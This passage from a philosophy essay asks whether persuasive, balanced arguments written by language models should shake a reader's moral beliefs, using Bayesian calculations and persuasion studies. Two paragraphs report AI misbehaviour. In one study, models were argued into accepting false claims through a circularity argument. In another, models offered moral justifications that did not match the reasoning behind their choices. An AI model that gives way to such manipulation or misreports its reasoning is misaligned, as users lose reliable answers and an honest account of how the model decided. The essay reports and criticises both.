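In the last row, an equally persuasive argument of the same kind for the other side would return her confidence from 0.6 to 0.5. So even when persuasiveness is slight evidence of truth, a balanced pair of arguments leaves her confidence where it was before she read either. But if her confidence of 0.8 already took account of the case for her belief, only the case against it is new. Her odds then fall from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, a confidence of 0.73. She should be less sure, but she has no reason to suspend judgment.

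Jones and colleagues' success rates of 81 percent for right answers and 71 percent for wrong ones would move a reader from 0.5 to only 0.53. The advantage of right answers also depended on how confident people were in their own. It was about one percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident. For people who were 90 percent confident, the researchers estimated success rates of 77 percent for right answers and 60 percent for wrong ones. If such a person's confidence is justified, the opposite answer starts with a 10 percent chance of being right. Being persuaded of it should raise her estimate to only about 12.5 percent, so she should usually distrust the feeling of being persuaded.

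These questions had known answers. For moral questions, nobody can measure how far persuasion favors truth without first deciding which moral conclusions are true. Readers can't easily learn it from experience either, because nobody who asks a model about the plank gets to see the right answer afterward. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the right answer after each conversation ended up following a consistently helpful model 67 percent of the time and a consistently misleading one 21 percent. Without that feedback, people followed the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the misleading one 48 percent.

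*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), which compares suspending judgment with AI systems that decline to answer, quotes an account on which suspension is justified when a person's evidence, on balance, supports neither side. A reader who starts with no view and gets two worthless arguments meets that condition. But she already met it before she asked the machine, and she would still meet it if she had read only one argument.

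### Balance that someone asked for

When a user tells a model to write equally strong cases for and against a claim, the balance comes from her instruction and would be the same whichever side was right. She learns more if she asks for the best case on each side without requiring them to be equally strong. If she was confident because she thought the other side had no good arguments, a good case for that side should make her less confident, as it should have done for the dead boy's father in Antiphon.

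Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, discuss the related problem of when opinions that nobody holds matter. If a tyrant has killed everyone who would have disagreed about some question, the survivors can't treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. But opinions that nobody holds can't always matter, since somebody could disagree about anything. Barnett and Li propose that an opinion matters only if we came to consider it in a suitable way. The tyrant's victims would have reached their opinions by thinking about the question, whereas a user who tells a model to disagree with her has picked an opinion for its conclusion.

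To check whether the balance comes from the instructions, one can give the model the same instructions about a question that isn't in doubt, such as whether a judge may take bribes. If the two cases again come out equally persuasive, it probably does. If the case for bribery is plainly worse, an even result on euthanasia is more informative, though it could still come from a developer's policy of presenting both sides.

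The balance could also come from a poor judge. When the small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested had a consistent preference, it agreed with people 93 percent of the time if they strongly preferred one argument, but only 55 percent if they rated the two nearly equal. So it was little help with the close cases that a Pyrrhonist cares about.

### Arguments that nobody believes

When two equally careful people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is mistaken, and each has some reason to wonder whether she is. Two opposing essays by one model don't give the reader the same reason for doubt, because the model did not reach both conclusions by studying the question.

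Asking the model what it really thinks may not help. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes attempts to talk models into false claims. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted at first. They all gave in after the researchers argued that a model can't show its reasoning to be reliable without relying on that reasoning, and so can't justify rejecting any particular claim. Agrippa's followers would have recognized this as the argument from circularity. It should not have persuaded the models, because a person can have good reason to reject a claim without being able to prove that her reasoning is reliable.

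A model's moral explanations can also fail to match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that reflected a much cruder kind of moral reasoning. The paper suggests that models may be ventriloquizing, that is, repeating the language of moral reasoning without using that reasoning to decide.

Models learned their arguments from people, many of whom meant what they wrote. The disagreement among those people may be a reason for doubt, but the reader probably already knew about it. When a model writes an essay in favor of euthanasia, that doesn't mean one more person favors it.

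An argument that nobody believes can still be a good one. The difference between causing a death and being at fault for it is worth a juror's attention, whatever Antiphon believed about the javelin case. Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once a person has examined the arguments, the mere fact that an equally capable person disagrees does not undermine her belief. If he is right, a reader loses little when the author is a machine with no opinion, because she should have been looking at the arguments anyway. If he is wrong, a disagreement between two sincere people should make her doubt her belief more than two opposing essays from one model.

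### When the reader can check the premises

In the calculations above, the reader's only evidence is that she was persuaded, but she can often examine the reasons themselves. Suppose the model's argument is that the stronger man may take the plank because one man will die either way and it makes no difference which. If the reader thinks it matters who had the plank first, she can reject the second premise without knowing how often the model is right. Or the argument may show that her rule against taking a plank from a weaker man would forbid a man to take back a plank that a weaker man had just stolen from him. She should revise her rule in that case, even though she had told the model to disagree with her.

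People don't always examine the reasons they are given. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice from a language model on everyday conflicts between their own interests and other people's. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In another experiment, a model that had earlier given poor advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. The participants seem to have accepted any advice that sounded acceptable. The calculations do apply to someone who reads this way, because she is relying on the fact that she was persuaded rather than on the reasons.

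Clark and Bringsjord recommend teaching formal logic from elementary school onward and building machines that check arguments for invalid steps. Either could expose the fallacy about capital punishment. But the argument that it makes no difference which man dies can be made without an invalid step, and checking its logic and facts wouldn't settle whether to accept its premise. The reader has to make her own moral judgment, which the Pyrrhonist says she isn't entitled to do.

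### Where the starting confidence came from

A Pyrrhonist can therefore ask how the reader got to 0.8. Bayes' rule determines how she should change her confidence, not what it should have been at the start. She may have learned from her parents that taking the plank is wrong, but other parents have taught their children differently. If an argument convinced her instead, a model could have written one for the opposite view.

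The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) applies the regress from Agrippa's modes to moral beliefs. The skeptic argues that if the reader infers her moral belief from other beliefs, at least one of those must also be moral, because facts alone don't establish what anyone ought to do. That belief would then need support too. She could answer that some moral beliefs need no inference. The skeptic replies that people disagree about beliefs that seem obvious to them, and that irrelevant things, such as the framing of a question, influence moral judgments.

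This is a serious problem for anyone whose belief rests on arguments she could not check. Such people may become more common. Most of the change in the moral outlook of Lyu and colleagues' participants remained two weeks after they talked to a model. In time, a person may forget that her view came from a chatbot and so treat it as her own starting point, when she ought to return to her earlier position.

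However, a machine's ability to argue both sides doesn't strengthen the regress argument for suspending judgment about all moral questions. Agrippa could have used that argument against someone who had never heard a counterargument. A pair of balanced essays wouldn't fix a flaw in it, and if it works, moral beliefs were unjustified long before anyone built a language model.

A confidence of 0.5 also needs defending, because an even split depends on how the options are divided. If the reader asks whether pushing the man off is wrong or not wrong, "wrong" gets a half, but it gets only a third if she asks whether the act is wrong, permitted or required. The Pyrrhonist can avoid this by declining to give any number, but then he has only described his own state of mind, which gives her no reason to move her confidence toward 0.5.

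The regress is also less troubling for some beliefs than for others. As the encyclopedia points out, people who disagree about abortion or capital punishment can still agree on other moral questions, and perhaps nobody denies that it is wrong to torture babies for pleasure. A model could probably write a defense of such torture if its developer allowed it to. But the argument would exist only because someone asked for it, nobody would believe it, and any reader could find a premise to reject. The Pyrrhonist's question is harder to answer when a belief is widely disputed and the person who holds it has never had to defend it.

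### If there is no single moral truth

A relativist would object to the word "true" in the calculations. If morality has no single truth, persuasion can't favor it, and a reader hasn't missed anything when the machine talks her out of her view. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar take a milder position in *Beyond Verdicts*, that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people can disagree. They surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, while only 10 assessed whether the answers were reasonable.

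Their position is plausible for a question such as how many weekends a man owes his aging parents. Several answers may be acceptable, but "none, even when they are dying" probably isn't. The reader can redo the calculation with "reasonable" in place of "true", to see whether the model persuades her more often when its conclusion is reasonable. If it can persuade her to neglect her dying parents as easily as to visit them, being persuaded is still a poor guide to what is reasonable.

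A thorough relativist has even less reason to suspend judgment. If taking the plank is wrong for one person and permissible for another, their views conflict no more than two people's reports of the wind in Plato's example, and each can keep his own. The relativist also can't treat balanced machine arguments as evidence that morality has no single truth, because Jones and colleagues' models produced persuasive arguments for both answers to physics questions that each had only one right answer.
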